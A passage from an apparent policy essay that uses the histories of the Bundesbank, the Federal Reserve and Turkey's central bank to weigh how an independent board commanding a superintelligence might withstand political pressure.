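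The 1957 Act therefore confirmed the independence the bank already had in practice. Adenauer accepted it partly because the government would now nominate the bank's directors. He replaced the old leadership with Karl Blessing, who seemed closer to industry, but Blessing promised to pursue the same objectives.

The Act instructed the Bundesbank to regulate money and credit "with the aim of safeguarding the currency". The bank also had to support the government's general economic policy, but the government could not give it instructions. According to Country Studies' *The Bundesbank*, the legislature clearly meant safeguarding the currency to override supporting the government's policy. Kennedy thinks the two duties left more room for argument, because the government could always dispute whether a particular rise in interest rates was needed to safeguard the currency. The bank also decided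 for itself how much inflation was "unavoidable", so even this unusually definite mandate gave it some choice over its goal.

A Central Bank Council set interest rates by simple majority. It consisted of directors in Frankfurt, whom the federal cabinet nominated, and the presidents of the regional central banks, of which there were eleven until 1992 and nine afterwards. According to the Bundesbank's translation of the Act, the upper house of parliament nominated the regional presidents on the proposal of the states. Members normally served eight years, twice a parliament's term, and could serve again. Ministers could attend meetings but not vote, and could postpone a decision for up to two weeks.

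This council would have been harder for a chancellor to take over than the model board would be for a president. Successive presidents nominate all of the model board's members, whereas state governments, some of them run by the opposition, chose many of the council's. But the law would have let Adenauer appoint enough directors to outvote the regional presidents. He appointed fewer, in keeping with a German custom of sharing such posts among the parties.

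These provisions were in ordinary legislation, not in the constitution, which requires a two-thirds vote to amend. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt used the possibility of changing the law as a threat in the late 1970s, when the council resisted his plan for the European Monetary System, an arrangement that limited movements between European currencies. The council and the chancellor then compromised. When parliament eventually amended the rules on independence, it strengthened them. The Bundesbank (1998) reported that Germany abolished the two-week postponement and raised the minimum term from two years to five in order to qualify for the euro. The changes took effect on 31 December 1997, a year before the bank handed control of interest rates to the European Central Bank.

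### Chancellors against the council

In the 1960s the Bundesbank won every dispute over interest rates that Berger and de Haan studied. In August 1965 Erhard, by then chancellor, was spending freely before an election, and an official from his government warned the council against raising rates further. The council approved the increase by ten votes to nine, and the bank soon blamed the government in its monthly report for the overheated economy. In May 1966 the council raised the rate again, this time unanimously. A recession followed, Erhard's coalition broke up over how to repair the budget, and Erhard, who had defended the bank in 1956, lost office. The next economics minister, Karl Schiller, came to the council in February 1967 to ask for a cut of three-quarters of a point. Two members supported that, but the council cut the rate by half a point.

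Schmidt had a similar experience. In February 1981, with inflation at about 5.5 per cent, the council raised the rate on its short-term loans to banks from 9 to 12 per cent at a single meeting. Schmidt had appointed the bank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, but called the bank's policy "very dangerous" to growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Karl Otto Poehl dies at 85; head of Germany's Bundesbank* (2014). When the bank refused to issue bonds for his party's social programmes, he tried to borrow through a state development bank. His coalition partners, the Free Democrats, shared the bank's worry about deficits, and in 1982 they left him and formed a government with Helmut Kohl.

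Officials with secure terms had done what ministers facing an election would not, as the theory of delegation predicts. But the council had also helped defeat the spending plans of elected governments, and in 1996 Schmidt complained that the Bundesbank seemed like a state within the state. Kennedy concludes that the bank went beyond monetary policy into general economic policy when it faced a weak government and expected to win. A board that commanded a superintelligence would have many more ways to exploit a government's weakness.

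### Inflation in Germany and elsewhere

German inflation averaged 2.7 per cent a year between 1948 and 1988. The table compares Germany with other rich countries in the 1980s. The figures come from *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992), which scores each central bank's legal independence from 0 to 1.

| Country | Legal independence | Average yearly inflation, 1980–89 (per cent) |
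|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 3 |
| Switzerland | 0.64 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 5 |
| Netherlands | 0.42 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 7 |
| Italy | 0.25 | 11 |
| France | 0.24 | 7 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 3 |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 5 |

Germany kept inflation lower than Britain, France or Italy did, but Japan matched Germany with one of the least independent central banks in the rich world. Cukierman and his co-authors attribute this to Japan's finance ministry, which had strong influence over the central bank and was itself unusually hostile to inflation.

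The best-known comparison is Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which covered sixteen industrial countries. Those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment. Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation without slowing growth or raising unemployment.

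Cukierman and colleagues studied central banks in 72 countries, 21 of them industrial, from 1950 to 1989. They coded sixteen features of each bank's charter, including the length of the governor's term, who could dismiss the governor, who had final authority in a dispute and how much the bank could lend to the government. They also counted how often the governor changed, to capture practice as well as law.

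In the industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. The gap between Germany's independence score and Belgium's corresponds to about three percentage points of inflation a year, by one estimate. In the developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but faster turnover of governors predicted higher inflation. A country with 10 per cent inflation when governors lasted five years on average would be expected to have about 21 per cent if they lasted two. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about thirteen months. Causation seems to run both ways, since high inflation in one decade also predicted more turnover in the next.

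These results do not clearly favour long terms. Among the industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect of the legal score, and the rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant. In *When central banks buy bonds*, a speech at the Bank of England, the economist Adam Posen gave a slightly different account of later research. He said that all the predictive power came from two protections, one against the government firing the governor without cause and one against it forcing the bank to buy its bonds.

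A ban on lending to the government blocks the request that a government short of money is most tempted to make. For a superintelligence, the nearest equivalent would be a prohibition, such as the ban on access to voting systems, rather than a fourteen-year term. The evidence on central banks therefore gives some support to a board that guards a short list of prohibitions, but it comes from correlations among a few dozen countries and concerns a much simpler task.

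### Whether the law or its supporters kept inflation low

A country that hates inflation might both create an independent central bank and keep prices stable, even if the bank's independence contributed little. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen 1995) argues that the crucial support came from the financial sector. Banks lose from unexpected inflation, have regular access to officials, and can defend a central bank when high interest rates make it unpopular.

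To test the idea, Posen built an index of how effectively a country's financial sector could oppose inflation. A country gained a point if its banks could also deal in securities or insurance, which would give financial firms a common outlook. It gained up to another point if some other agency supervised the banks, so that they had no dispute with the central bank over supervision. A federal constitution added a third point, on the theory that it gives organized national interests more influence. Posen then subtracted the probability that two randomly chosen legislators came from different parties.

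Among seventeen industrial countries between 1950 and 1989, those with higher scores on this index tended to have more independent central banks and lower inflation. A score higher by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries, corresponded to annual inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen included the index, legal independence no longer helped to predict inflation.

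The index is a crude measure. In the 1980s Belgium had the highest score of any country in the sample, yet its central bank was at the bottom of the table for legal independence. Posen argued that low inflation needs both an interest group that wants it and a central bank with the legal means to produce it, so he did not dismiss independence as useless.

Posen's evidence also counts against the credibility argument. If workers found an independent bank's promises more believable, they would moderate their wage demands sooner, and bringing inflation down would put fewer people out of work. Posen cites several studies that found job losses were, if anything, greater where the bank was more independent. Independent banks may therefore have kept inflation low mainly by tolerating unemployment that elected politicians would not have accepted.

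Ana Carolina Garriga later coded the central bank laws of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012, and Davide Romelli dated individual reforms year by year. Researchers can now compare a country before and after a reform, which removes the influence of lasting national traits. Research using Garriga's data has found that legal independence is associated with lower inflation in developing countries too, especially the more democratic ones. This weakens Posen's objection but does not refute it, because a change in opinion among the public or in the financial sector could cause both the reform and the fall in inflation.

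### The 1990 currency union

The Bundesbank suffered its worst defeat after the Berlin Wall fell. On 5 February 1990 Pöhl spoke to Chancellor Kohl at length by telephone and then consulted the finance minister, Theo Waigel. On 6 February he met the head of East Germany's central bank in East Berlin, and the two men told reporters it was too early to think about a currency union. By ten o'clock that evening Kohl had decided to offer one. He announced the offer to the press without trying to tell Pöhl first. The next day the cabinet persuaded Pöhl to support the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Asks E. German Talks Now on Economy, Currency* (1990).

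Kohl was in a hurry because he thought the chance to unite Germany might not last. Mikhail Gorbachev's position in the Soviet Union was weakening, and Britain and France seemed opposed. East Germany would also hold its first free election on 18 March, and Kohl saw it as a referendum on unification that his party had to win.

The second dispute was over the rate at which East Germans could exchange their money. The Bundesbank recommended two eastern marks for one western mark and campaigned publicly for it. Most West Germans opposed a rate of one to one, but large crowds of East Germans demonstrated for it. In April the government offered one to one for wages, pensions and some savings. The Los Angeles Times' *Kohl Offers 1 to 1 Exchange Rate for E. German Money* reported that Kohl had rejected the bank's advice for the second time in two months, and said the two defeats had severely damaged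 its reputation for resisting political pressure. The bank won only a small concession. According to its own history, every adult could exchange up to 4,000 marks of savings at one to one. Wages converted at the same rate.

The government then created a fund to rebuild the East, again ignoring the bank, which would have to issue the debt. Pöhl later said he probably should have resigned over it. In March 1991 he told a European Parliament committee that the results of the currency union had been a "disaster" (OMFIF, *The Karl Otto Pöhl guide to central banking behaviour*, 2014), and the mark fell sharply. He also opposed a government plan to give the five new eastern states seats on the council. In May he announced that he would leave. Fox News' *Karl Otto Poehl, anti-inflation hawk who led German central bank* reports that he spoke of "very many reasons" but stressed personal ones, so his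 departure was not simply a protest.

The bank was right about some of the economics. Eastern wages were far too high for what eastern factories could produce, and much of the region's industry collapsed. But Kennedy blames the later inflationary pressure more on government borrowing, which reached 140 billion marks in 1991, than on the exchange rate. The council also could not determine from its mandate to safeguard the currency how much inflation was worth risking for national unity. Kohl had to make that judgement, and voters could hold him responsible for it.

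The bank kept its main power after the defeat, and it responded to the government's borrowing by raising its discount rate as high as 8.75 per cent. High German rates also drew money away from weaker currencies and helped to force the British pound and the Italian lira out of the European Monetary System in September 1992. British and Italian citizens had no say in choosing the bank's council. Foreigners could object much more strongly, on the same grounds, to a national board that commanded a superintelligence.

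### The 1997 plan to revalue the gold

Seven years later the bank and the same chancellor fought over an accounting rule. Germany had to keep its 1997 budget deficit within the limit for joining the euro, and Waigel was short of money. The Bundesbank held 95 million ounces of gold, which it valued in its accounts at far less than the market price. If it raised the valuation, it would record a large profit that it could pay to the government.

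On 15 May 1997 Waigel flew to Frankfurt to put the idea to the council. Business Standard's *In Storm-Tossed Waters* reports that he wanted to change the law governing the Bundesbank and use some of the expected profit of 40 billion marks to meet the limit. The council publicly rejected the plan as an attack on its independence. In early June Waigel agreed to put off the payment until 1998, too late to improve the 1997 figures. The foreword to Kennedy's study attributes this outcome to a public outcry that reinforced the bank's position.

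The law explains part of the difference between the two outcomes. Currency union with another state was for the two governments and their parliaments to decide, and the Bundesbank could only advise. The gold was in the bank's own accounts, so Waigel needed either its cooperation or a new law. Kohl's coalition had a majority in the Bundestag and could have passed one. The coalition gave way largely because it would have lost too much support by changing the law.

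Public opinion was also far more united in 1997. In 1990 many West Germans supported the bank, but the East Germans who wanted the better rate were about to vote, and Kohl could present the bank's objections as technicalities compared with a goal set out in the constitution. He had no such cause in 1997, when his government seemed to be using a bookkeeping trick to meet the strict conditions for joining the euro that it had insisted other countries meet.

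The government thus lost to the Bundesbank when it wanted several billion marks but won when it wanted to reunite the country. Many disputes over a superintelligence would resemble the second case. A president who wanted to use the system against a foreign attack, or to cure a disease sooner than the board thought safe, could also describe the board's objections as technicalities.

### Who would defend a new board

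Germans had seen inflation destroy their money twice within about 25 years, in the early 1920s and again after the Second World War. The Bundesbank's mandate therefore addressed a danger that many families remembered. The bank also had decades to earn trust. In a survey from around 1990, Germans gave it 2.1 out of 3, compared with 0.6 for the federal government and 0.9 for the lower house of parliament.

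A board in command of a superintelligence would start with no track record, and probably with no shared memory of the harm it existed to prevent. A near-disaster could create that memory, but if it happened while the board was in charge, it might turn the public against the board instead.

Posen's argument also raises the question of who would gain enough from the board's independence to defend it year after year. Banks disliked inflation whichever party was in office. Opposition parties would have a strong reason to keep a superintelligence out of the government's hands, but they would lose it once they won an election. The company that built the system and the agencies that used it would be as well organized as the banks were, but they might prefer a board that did what they asked.

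Berger and de Haan describe a theory of Cukierman's about how politicians respond to the fear of losing office. If the parties trust each other to respect the rules, a government that expects to lose will delegate power to limit what its successors can do. If they do not, it will tighten its own control, because it expects the next government to rewrite the law anyway. West Germany, where the parties customarily shared important posts, was closer to the first case. Parties that suspected each other of planning to use a superintelligence to stay in power would be in the second.

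The Bundesbank also won much of its support by arguing in public. Its council met in private and kept its minutes sealed for thirty years, but it announced its decisions at once, and its monthly reports criticized the government's budgets. Voters could follow the argument because they knew what had happened to prices. The model board would have to keep secrets, so it often could not reveal what a president had asked for or why the board had refused. If the president then tried to remove a member, newspapers would have little to report and voters would not know whose side to take. A published list of prohibitions would help, because the board could at least announce which one the president wanted to change.

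## The Federal Reserve under pressure from presidents, war and financial crisis

The Bundesbank lost to Chancellor Kohl over a decision that belonged to governments, but the Federal Reserve has given way on interest rates, which Congress had authorized it to set. It held rates down for the Treasury for almost nine years from 1942, and it cut them before the 1972 election while President Nixon was demanding easier money. It did so even though the Treasury secretary has had no seat on its board since the Banking Act of 1935, and no president tried to dismiss one of its governors until Donald Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook in 2025.

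### The wartime peg

In April 1942, four months after the United States entered the Second World War, the Federal Reserve agreed to a Treasury request to hold the rate on short-term Treasury bills at three-eighths of 1 per cent. It also kept the yield on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5 per cent, as Romero recounts in *The Treasury-Fed Accord*. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so the Federal Reserve had to buy whatever bonds investors offered at the fixed price. It paid with newly created money and so lost control of the money supply. Its chairman, Marriner Eccles, would have preferred to pay for the war with higher taxes, but he and his colleagues decided to put winning the war first.

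The peg outlasted the war by five and a half years. Consumer prices rose 17.6 per cent in the year to June 1947 and 9.5 per cent in the year after. President Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, wanted to keep the peg to protect the value of the war bonds citizens had bought. Truman had bought similar bonds during the First World War and watched their price fall.

Federal Reserve officials did not fight him at first, partly because they expected to lose. In May 1947 the directors of the Reserve Bank in Philadelphia asked for action against inflation. The governors replied that the Treasury would take such a dispute to the president, who would take it to Congress, and that the system's freedom of action "would in all probability be promptly terminated". Hetzel and Leach quote the letter in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*. Lohmann's model predicts this early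 concession. But the governors also dismissed the idea that a central bank could do much about inflation in the same letter, so they may have believed they were giving up very little.

Governors' fourteen-year terms did not protect the chairmanship, which comes up for renewal every four years. In January 1948 Truman declined to reappoint Eccles as chairman and chose Thomas McCabe, a businessman. But Truman could not remove Eccles from the board, and Eccles stayed on as an ordinary governor with a term that ran until 1958.

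### How the committee broke free in 1951

In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, decided to raise the rate on one-year Treasury securities from 1.25 to 1.375 per cent. Treasury Secretary Snyder tried to stop it by immediately announcing a large issue of new notes at the old rate. The Federal Reserve bought the notes at his price to keep the sale from failing, but sold its other short-term securities at lower prices, which raised market rates anyway.

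China entered the Korean War in November 1950, and Americans rushed to buy goods before shortages came. Over the next three months prices rose at an annual rate of 21 per cent. Truman wrote to Thomas McCabe, the Federal Reserve's chairman, that a collapse in bond prices was what Stalin wanted. On 31 January 1951 Truman called the whole Federal Open Market Committee to the White House, which no president had done before. Before the meeting, McCabe told the members that they could resign or do as the president asked. Allan Sproul, who ran the New York Reserve Bank, proposed asking Congress to settle the matter. James Vardaman, a governor and an old friend of Truman's, argued that in such times the governors "ceased to be civilian officers of the government", and said he would do whatever the commander-in-chief requested.

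The committee promised Truman nothing, but the White House announced the next morning that the committee had pledged to keep government bonds stable for as long as the emergency lasted. It then released a letter in which Truman thanked the members for their assurance. Without consulting anyone, Eccles gave the newspapers the committee's record of the meeting, which contained no such pledge.

When the Federal Open Market Committee met again, McCabe asked whether the Defense Production Act of 1950, an emergency law, allowed the president to give the committee orders. The committee's lawyer thought it did not, according to the minutes (Federal Open Market Committee, 1951). Eccles told his colleagues that they were "almost solely responsible for this inflation" and should act on their own judgement until Congress changed the rules.

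The committee had little open support. Three Democratic senators pressed McCabe to do nothing while Snyder was in hospital for an eye operation, and one of them wrote that Soviet leaders were counting on Americans to quarrel over economic policy. The large banks would not back the committee either. The committee still told the Treasury that from 19 February it would no longer maintain the existing situation in the bond market. The Treasury had debts to refinance and could not risk a public fight, so an assistant secretary, William McChesney Martin, negotiated a settlement. The two sides announced the Treasury–Fed Accord on 4 March.

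The Federal Reserve agreed to support the price of one new five-year note, but only up to $200 million. It spent that in three days and refused to spend more. Its break with the Treasury was still gradual. Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951 and why is it important* cites the economist Edward Nelson, who found that the Federal Reserve had also agreed not to raise short-term rates in the first years and did not fully cut the link until 1953.

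Truman responded by pushing McCabe to resign and giving the chairmanship to Martin, the Treasury's negotiator. Many on Wall Street assumed that the Treasury had recaptured the central bank, but Martin defended its independence for almost nineteen years. Hetzel and Leach report that Truman met Martin by chance on a New York street, said "traitor" and walked on.

No statute changed in 1951, so a change in the law cannot be the reason the Federal Reserve won that year after submitting since 1942. In Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern economy* (2022), Hetzel says that once the newspapers had printed the committee's account, Treasury officials knew Congress would not support them. A lending scandal and then the dismissal of General MacArthur in April also left Truman too unpopular to reopen the dispute. But the law did help by preventing Truman from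 dismissing Eccles in 1948, so Eccles was still at the Federal Reserve to expose the false announcement.

A board in command of a superintelligence would find Vardaman's argument much harder to resist. A superintelligence, unlike bond yields, might be running the air defences, and a president could say with some justification that a commander-in-chief must control it. Publishing the record of a meeting with the president, as Eccles did, would probably be a crime, because the record would contain military secrets. The peg also shows that wartime instructions can long outlast the war. A board might allow the system to read private messages during a war and find years later that the agencies using them opposed every attempt to stop, as the Treasury did once it was used to borrowing at 2.5 per cent.

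### Nixon, Burns and the 1972 election

Richard Nixon blamed his defeat in the 1960 presidential election partly on a weak economy. The economist Arthur Burns had warned him that March that a downturn was coming and urged looser credit, but President Eisenhower's cabinet did not act. In 1969, Nixon nominated Burns to head the Federal Reserve. An aide later recalled that Nixon told Burns he was counting on him to prevent a recession, and laughed about "the myth of the autonomous Fed".

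*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) transcribes the conversations about monetary policy that Nixon secretly recorded. On 10 October 1971 Nixon told Burns that this would be the last conservative administration in Washington, apparently meaning if he lost re-election. Burns answered that banks already had plenty of money to lend, and that he could lose control of his board. But two months later, when unemployment had risen slightly to 6 per cent, Burns told Nixon by telephone that he had cut the discount rate, which the Federal Reserve charges banks, for the second time in a month, and that he had done it to put the rate-setting committee on notice. Nixon advised him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". Four days later the committee voted unanimously for easier money, although one member said he did so reluctantly and another had "serious doubts".

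Nixon put pressure on Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman, without needing to threaten dismissal. He let Burns know that the president, not the chairman, would choose new governors, and he did not nominate the man Burns apparently wanted. His staff leaked a proposal to enlarge the board so that Nixon could appoint a majority, and planted a false story that Burns had asked for a large pay rise. In February 1972 Nixon told Burns that he didn't care what the Federal Reserve did in April, when a change in policy would come too late to affect the economy before the November election.

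The overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers fell from 8.7 per cent at the start of 1970 to 3.4 per cent in February 1972. Nixon won the 1972 election in a landslide. Inflation rose from 3.6 per cent in 1972 to 9.6 per cent in 1973 and 11.8 per cent in 1974.

Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on Nixon. Some cut in rates was normal after the 1970 recession, and many respected economists agreed with Burns that the economy had room to grow. Burns told Congress in 1971 that the rules of economics were not working as they used to, because a slump had failed to slow inflation. He relied instead on wage and price controls, which Nixon imposed that August. Burns had called for them since May 1970, when Nixon still opposed them, which suggests he was not simply following Nixon's wishes. The end of the controls in 1973 let prices jump, and the oil embargo that autumn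 pushed them up further.

Other evidence suggests that Burns did yield. In a 1957 book he had written that inflation would run away only if monetary and fiscal policy became "utterly reckless". Christina and David Romer estimated how the Federal Reserve usually responds to the economy, and found that it eased by more than 1.5 percentage points beyond that response in the last quarter of 1971 alone. Committee members cast 22 dissenting votes between Burns's arrival and the election, 20 of them for tighter policy. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of 17 dissents were for easier policy.

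Abrams concludes that we may never know Burns's motives. Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012) are more confident about Nixon's, and argue in *The Political Business Cycle* that he understood the long-term harm and accepted it. Pressure and mistaken theory probably worked together, since a chairman who believes easy money will do little harm has a respectable reason to give the president what he wants.

Nixon's request about April is the most worrying one for a board that commanded a superintelligence, because he was asking for a change of timing. A president could similarly ask the model board to have the system finish work on a popular medicine by October, or put off a painful reorganization of the ports until December. Each member could find an honest argument for agreeing, and no published list of prohibitions would cover such a request. Burns's colleagues at least left a record of their doubts.

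### Measuring the cost of pressure

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) tries to estimate how such pressure affects the economy. Drechsel went through the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama and found more than 800 meetings, calls and meals with Federal Reserve officials between 1933 and 2016. These contacts lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92 per cent were with the chair. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6.

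A president may call the chair in a recession simply to ask for advice, so the number of contacts alone does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore uses a statistical model of six quarterly series, including contacts, interest rates, prices and output, in which each series depends on the previous two years of all six. A shock is any movement that those past values do not predict. He defines a political pressure shock as one that raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices. He also requires this kind of shock to account for most of the jump in contacts in the second half of 1971, when Nixon and Burns met 34 times. He can then use the model to look for similar shocks in other years.

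Drechsel thus assumed the immediate rise in prices. The findings are how large the rise becomes, how long it lasts and what happens to output, which the method left unrestricted. The table compares the effects of pressure with those of an ordinary policy easing that cuts interest rates by about as much.

| | Political pressure | Ordinary easing |
|---|---|---|
| Price level | about 4 per cent higher after several years | back to where it began within a few quarters |
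| Output | no clear change | about 2 per cent higher after two years |
| Inflation that forecasters expect, five to six years later | about 4 points higher | about 1 point higher |

The figures for pressure are for ten extra contacts in one quarter. Half of Nixon's 34 contacts is 17, so the 4 per cent price effect is multiplied by 1.7. This gives Drechsel's headline estimate that half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over a decade. American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so by this estimate most of that inflation had other causes. In the model, pressure was also substantial under Presidents Ford and Carter, and almost absent under Clinton.

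The estimates are imprecise, and the effect on prices is weaker when Drechsel leaves out the years before 1951. In *Discussion*, a commentary on an earlier version of Drechsel's paper, Handlan (2024) pointed to the many other shocks of the 1970s. Drechsel tests for one of them, the end of the dollar's link to gold in August 1971, by looking for a general inflationary shock that year without using the data on contacts. He finds only a brief rise in prices, which somewhat supports his reading.

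Drechsel attributes the difference between the columns to people noticing the pressure. Newspapers reported the quarrel between Nixon and Burns, and when he restricts the analysis to pressure that also increases news coverage, the effect on prices roughly doubles. He argues that entirely secret pressure should have the same effect as an ordinary easing. Counting contacts also misses pressure that presidents apply in public. Trump had only nine contacts with the chair in his first term, though that count is less complete. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) captures public pressure by counting news articles about political pressure over four decades. It finds that pressure comes in bursts around particular confrontations and rarely favours higher rates.

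The same mechanism would damage a board's promises to foreign governments. A rival that read about a president berating the board might stop believing the board's assurance that the superintelligence would not attack, even if every member had stood firm. Secrecy would help only until the first leak, after which the rival would wonder about other meetings it had not heard of.

### Emergency lending in 2008 and 2020

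The Federal Reserve's powers grew in the financial crisis of 2008. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, let the Federal Reserve lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but it had made no such loans since the 1930s. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to run out of cash. Lending under Section 13(3) required the votes of five governors, but two seats were vacant and one governor was travelling. The remaining four used an emergency exception that Congress had created after the attacks of September 2001. The Federal Reserve then lent about $29 billion against assets that JPMorgan Chase did not want, so that JPMorgan would buy the rest of the firm.

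Six months later it let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, fail. The next day it agreed to lend $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury eventually authorized a total of $182.3 billion for AIG, according to HousingWire's *GAO criticizes Feds handling AIG bailout*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Reserve System* (2011) that total emergency lending peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008.

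The Treasury had to ask Congress for its own $700 billion rescue fund, and the House of Representatives voted the request down before passing a revised version. The Federal Reserve could act without a vote because Congress had granted it the power in 1932, though few of those legislators can have imagined that four or five officials would use it to decide which giant financial firms survived. According to HousingWire, the Federal Reserve did not write down its full interpretation of its authority over AIG or the basis of its decisions, and the law did not require it to.

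Officials had good reasons to act quickly. Signs of trouble at AIG had appeared a year earlier, but they told the GAO that they became acutely aware of its condition only that September, which left them days to act. The emergency borrowers repaid their loans, and AIG's failure might have cost the public far more than the risk of rescuing it.

Congress narrowed the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Emergency loans must now go through a programme open to many borrowers, so that the Federal Reserve cannot rescue a single company. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance, and Congress must receive a report within seven days. In the pandemic a decade later, the Federal Reserve went further under these rules than it had in 2008. It bought corporate bonds and offered loans to medium-sized businesses, states and cities. This time Congress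 had voted $454 billion to absorb possible losses.

The Treasury's consent also mattered for extending the programmes. In November 2020, after President Trump had lost the election, his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, refused to extend the ones that relied on this money and asked for the unused part back. The Federal Reserve said publicly that it would rather keep them, then complied. Mnuchin thought the programmes had done their job and that Congress had meant them to end. Democrats accused him of taking a tool away from the next administration. Both could be true. An elected government that can switch off emergency powers will sometimes do so for partisan reasons.

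Some economists want a sharper line between the Fed's responsibilities and those of elected officials. Plosser's *Federal Reserve Independence* returns to Marvin Goodfriend's 1994 proposal for a second Treasury–Fed accord, on credit policy. Goodfriend argued that lending to chosen borrowers puts taxpayers' money at risk, and that such decisions belong to elected officials. The idea still comes up in Congress. In March, Hoenig (2026) gave the testimony *Should There Be a New Treasury–Fed Accord?* to a House task force that was revisiting the 1951 accord.

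### Bankers on the boards

The crisis also raised the question of capture, because the Federal Reserve was rescuing an industry that helps to run it. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks has nine directors. POGO's *GAO Raises Serious Concerns about Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Transparency* explains that member banks elect three to represent themselves and three to represent the public, and the governors in Washington appoint the other three. The directors choose the Reserve Bank's president, subject to the governors' approval, but since 2010 the three who represent the banks have had no say in the choice. Five of the twelve presidents vote on interest rates.

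The GAO's October 2011 review found that all three kinds of director could have ties to finance. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, sat on the board of the New York Reserve Bank while his company was using several emergency programmes, according to American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed*. Stephen Friedman chaired the same board while he was a director of Goldman Sachs, and bought Goldman shares during the crisis. Three days after the governors authorized the AIG rescue, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, Timothy Geithner, gave a conflict-of-interest waiver to a senior official on his staff who owned an interest in AIG and was helping to make decisions about the company. Felsenthal and da Costa (2011), in *Geithner gave Fed official waiver on AIG holdings*, add that the GAO thought the proper procedures had been followed.

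This does not prove that the banks got their way. The GAO found no evidence that the directors took part in approving emergency loans or setting their terms, and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, pointed out that the GAO had found no special treatment of their firms. A subtler kind of capture would leave no such evidence. AIG's trading partners, many of them large banks, received full value for contracts that would have been worth much less if AIG had gone bankrupt. Officials said they had no lawful way to force a discount. The economist Willem Buiter had already accused the Federal Reserve of "cognitive regulatory capture" in August 2008, meaning that its staff had come to see the world as Wall Street did.

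The usual defence of relying on insiders is that the Federal Reserve had to act quickly. Few people could value AIG's assets over a weekend, and nearly all of them worked in the markets concerned. The Reserve Banks, mainly New York's, awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million for help with the emergency work, according to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Report on Emergency Actions Taken by the Federal Reserve*. *Federal Reserve audit highlights possible conflicts of interest* (2011) reported that the auditors thought the Federal Reserve had generally managed the money soundly, but that its safeguards against conflicts of interest had lagged behind its actions.

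That defence is convincing for the first week of a crisis but much less convincing for the following two years. It also does not explain why the Federal Reserve lacked suitable rules beforehand, since an agency can decide in quiet times which holdings its advisers must sell. A board in command of a superintelligence would have even fewer advisers to choose from. The Federal Reserve could choose among rival banks and asset managers, but the engineers who understood the superintelligence might all own shares in the one company that built it. If they advised that only an expensive new version could deal with the emergency, the board would struggle to find anyone qualified to disagree.

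### When emergencies come often

The Federal Reserve has made emergency loans under the 1932 law during the Depression, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, and after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. A board in command of a superintelligence might face emergencies far more often, such as an attack on the power grid, a new pathogen or a rival state's system behaving in ways nobody can explain. The board would have only hours to decide what to do about some of them. If each emergency added a standing instruction, and officials fought to keep the ones they found useful, the board could be running the country largely on emergency orders within a few years.

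Limits modeled on the 2010 rules could require an emergency instruction to have the consent of a second body, be reported promptly to the legislature, and apply to a type of danger instead of a named person or company. But if the second body answers to the president, the president could refuse to approve urgent defences until the board gave way on another matter, and would then have more influence over the board than Nixon ever had over Burns. Consent from a small committee of legislators from several parties would be safer, although slower.

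An expiry date on emergency instructions might do more. The wartime peg had none, so ending it took a public confrontation with a president. An obedient superintelligence would stop following an emergency instruction on the day it lapsed, unless the board renewed it. Four members of the model board could keep renewing it indefinitely, so the law would need to require a larger majority each time, perhaps five votes for the first renewal and six for the next.

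## Turkey's central bank and the dismissal of its governors

Nixon pressured Arthur Burns through leaks and threats to his influence but never tried to dismiss him. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey removed five central bank governors between July 2019 and February 2024, although the central bank law still listed only narrow grounds for removal.

### The independence law of 2001

In February 2001 a banking crisis forced Turkey to float the lira, and the government turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for more help. Two months later parliament rewrote the central bank law. The current text, Resmî Gazete's *Türkiye Cumhuriyet Merkez Bankası Kanunu* (1970), makes price stability the bank's main objective and lets the bank choose its policy. The bank sets the inflation target together with the government, and supports growth and employment only where this does not conflict with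 price stability. The reform also stopped the bank from lending to the Treasury. Limits of this kind were the best predictor of low inflation in industrial countries.

The cabinet appointed the governor for five years, but the appointment needed the signature of the president, who was then separate from the government. In 2006 President Ahmet Necdet Sezer refused to sign the appointment of the candidate preferred by Erdoğan, then prime minister. A governor could lose the post only by breaking the ban on outside jobs, trading and shareholdings, or by becoming permanently unable to do the work, so disagreement over interest rates was not a ground for removal.

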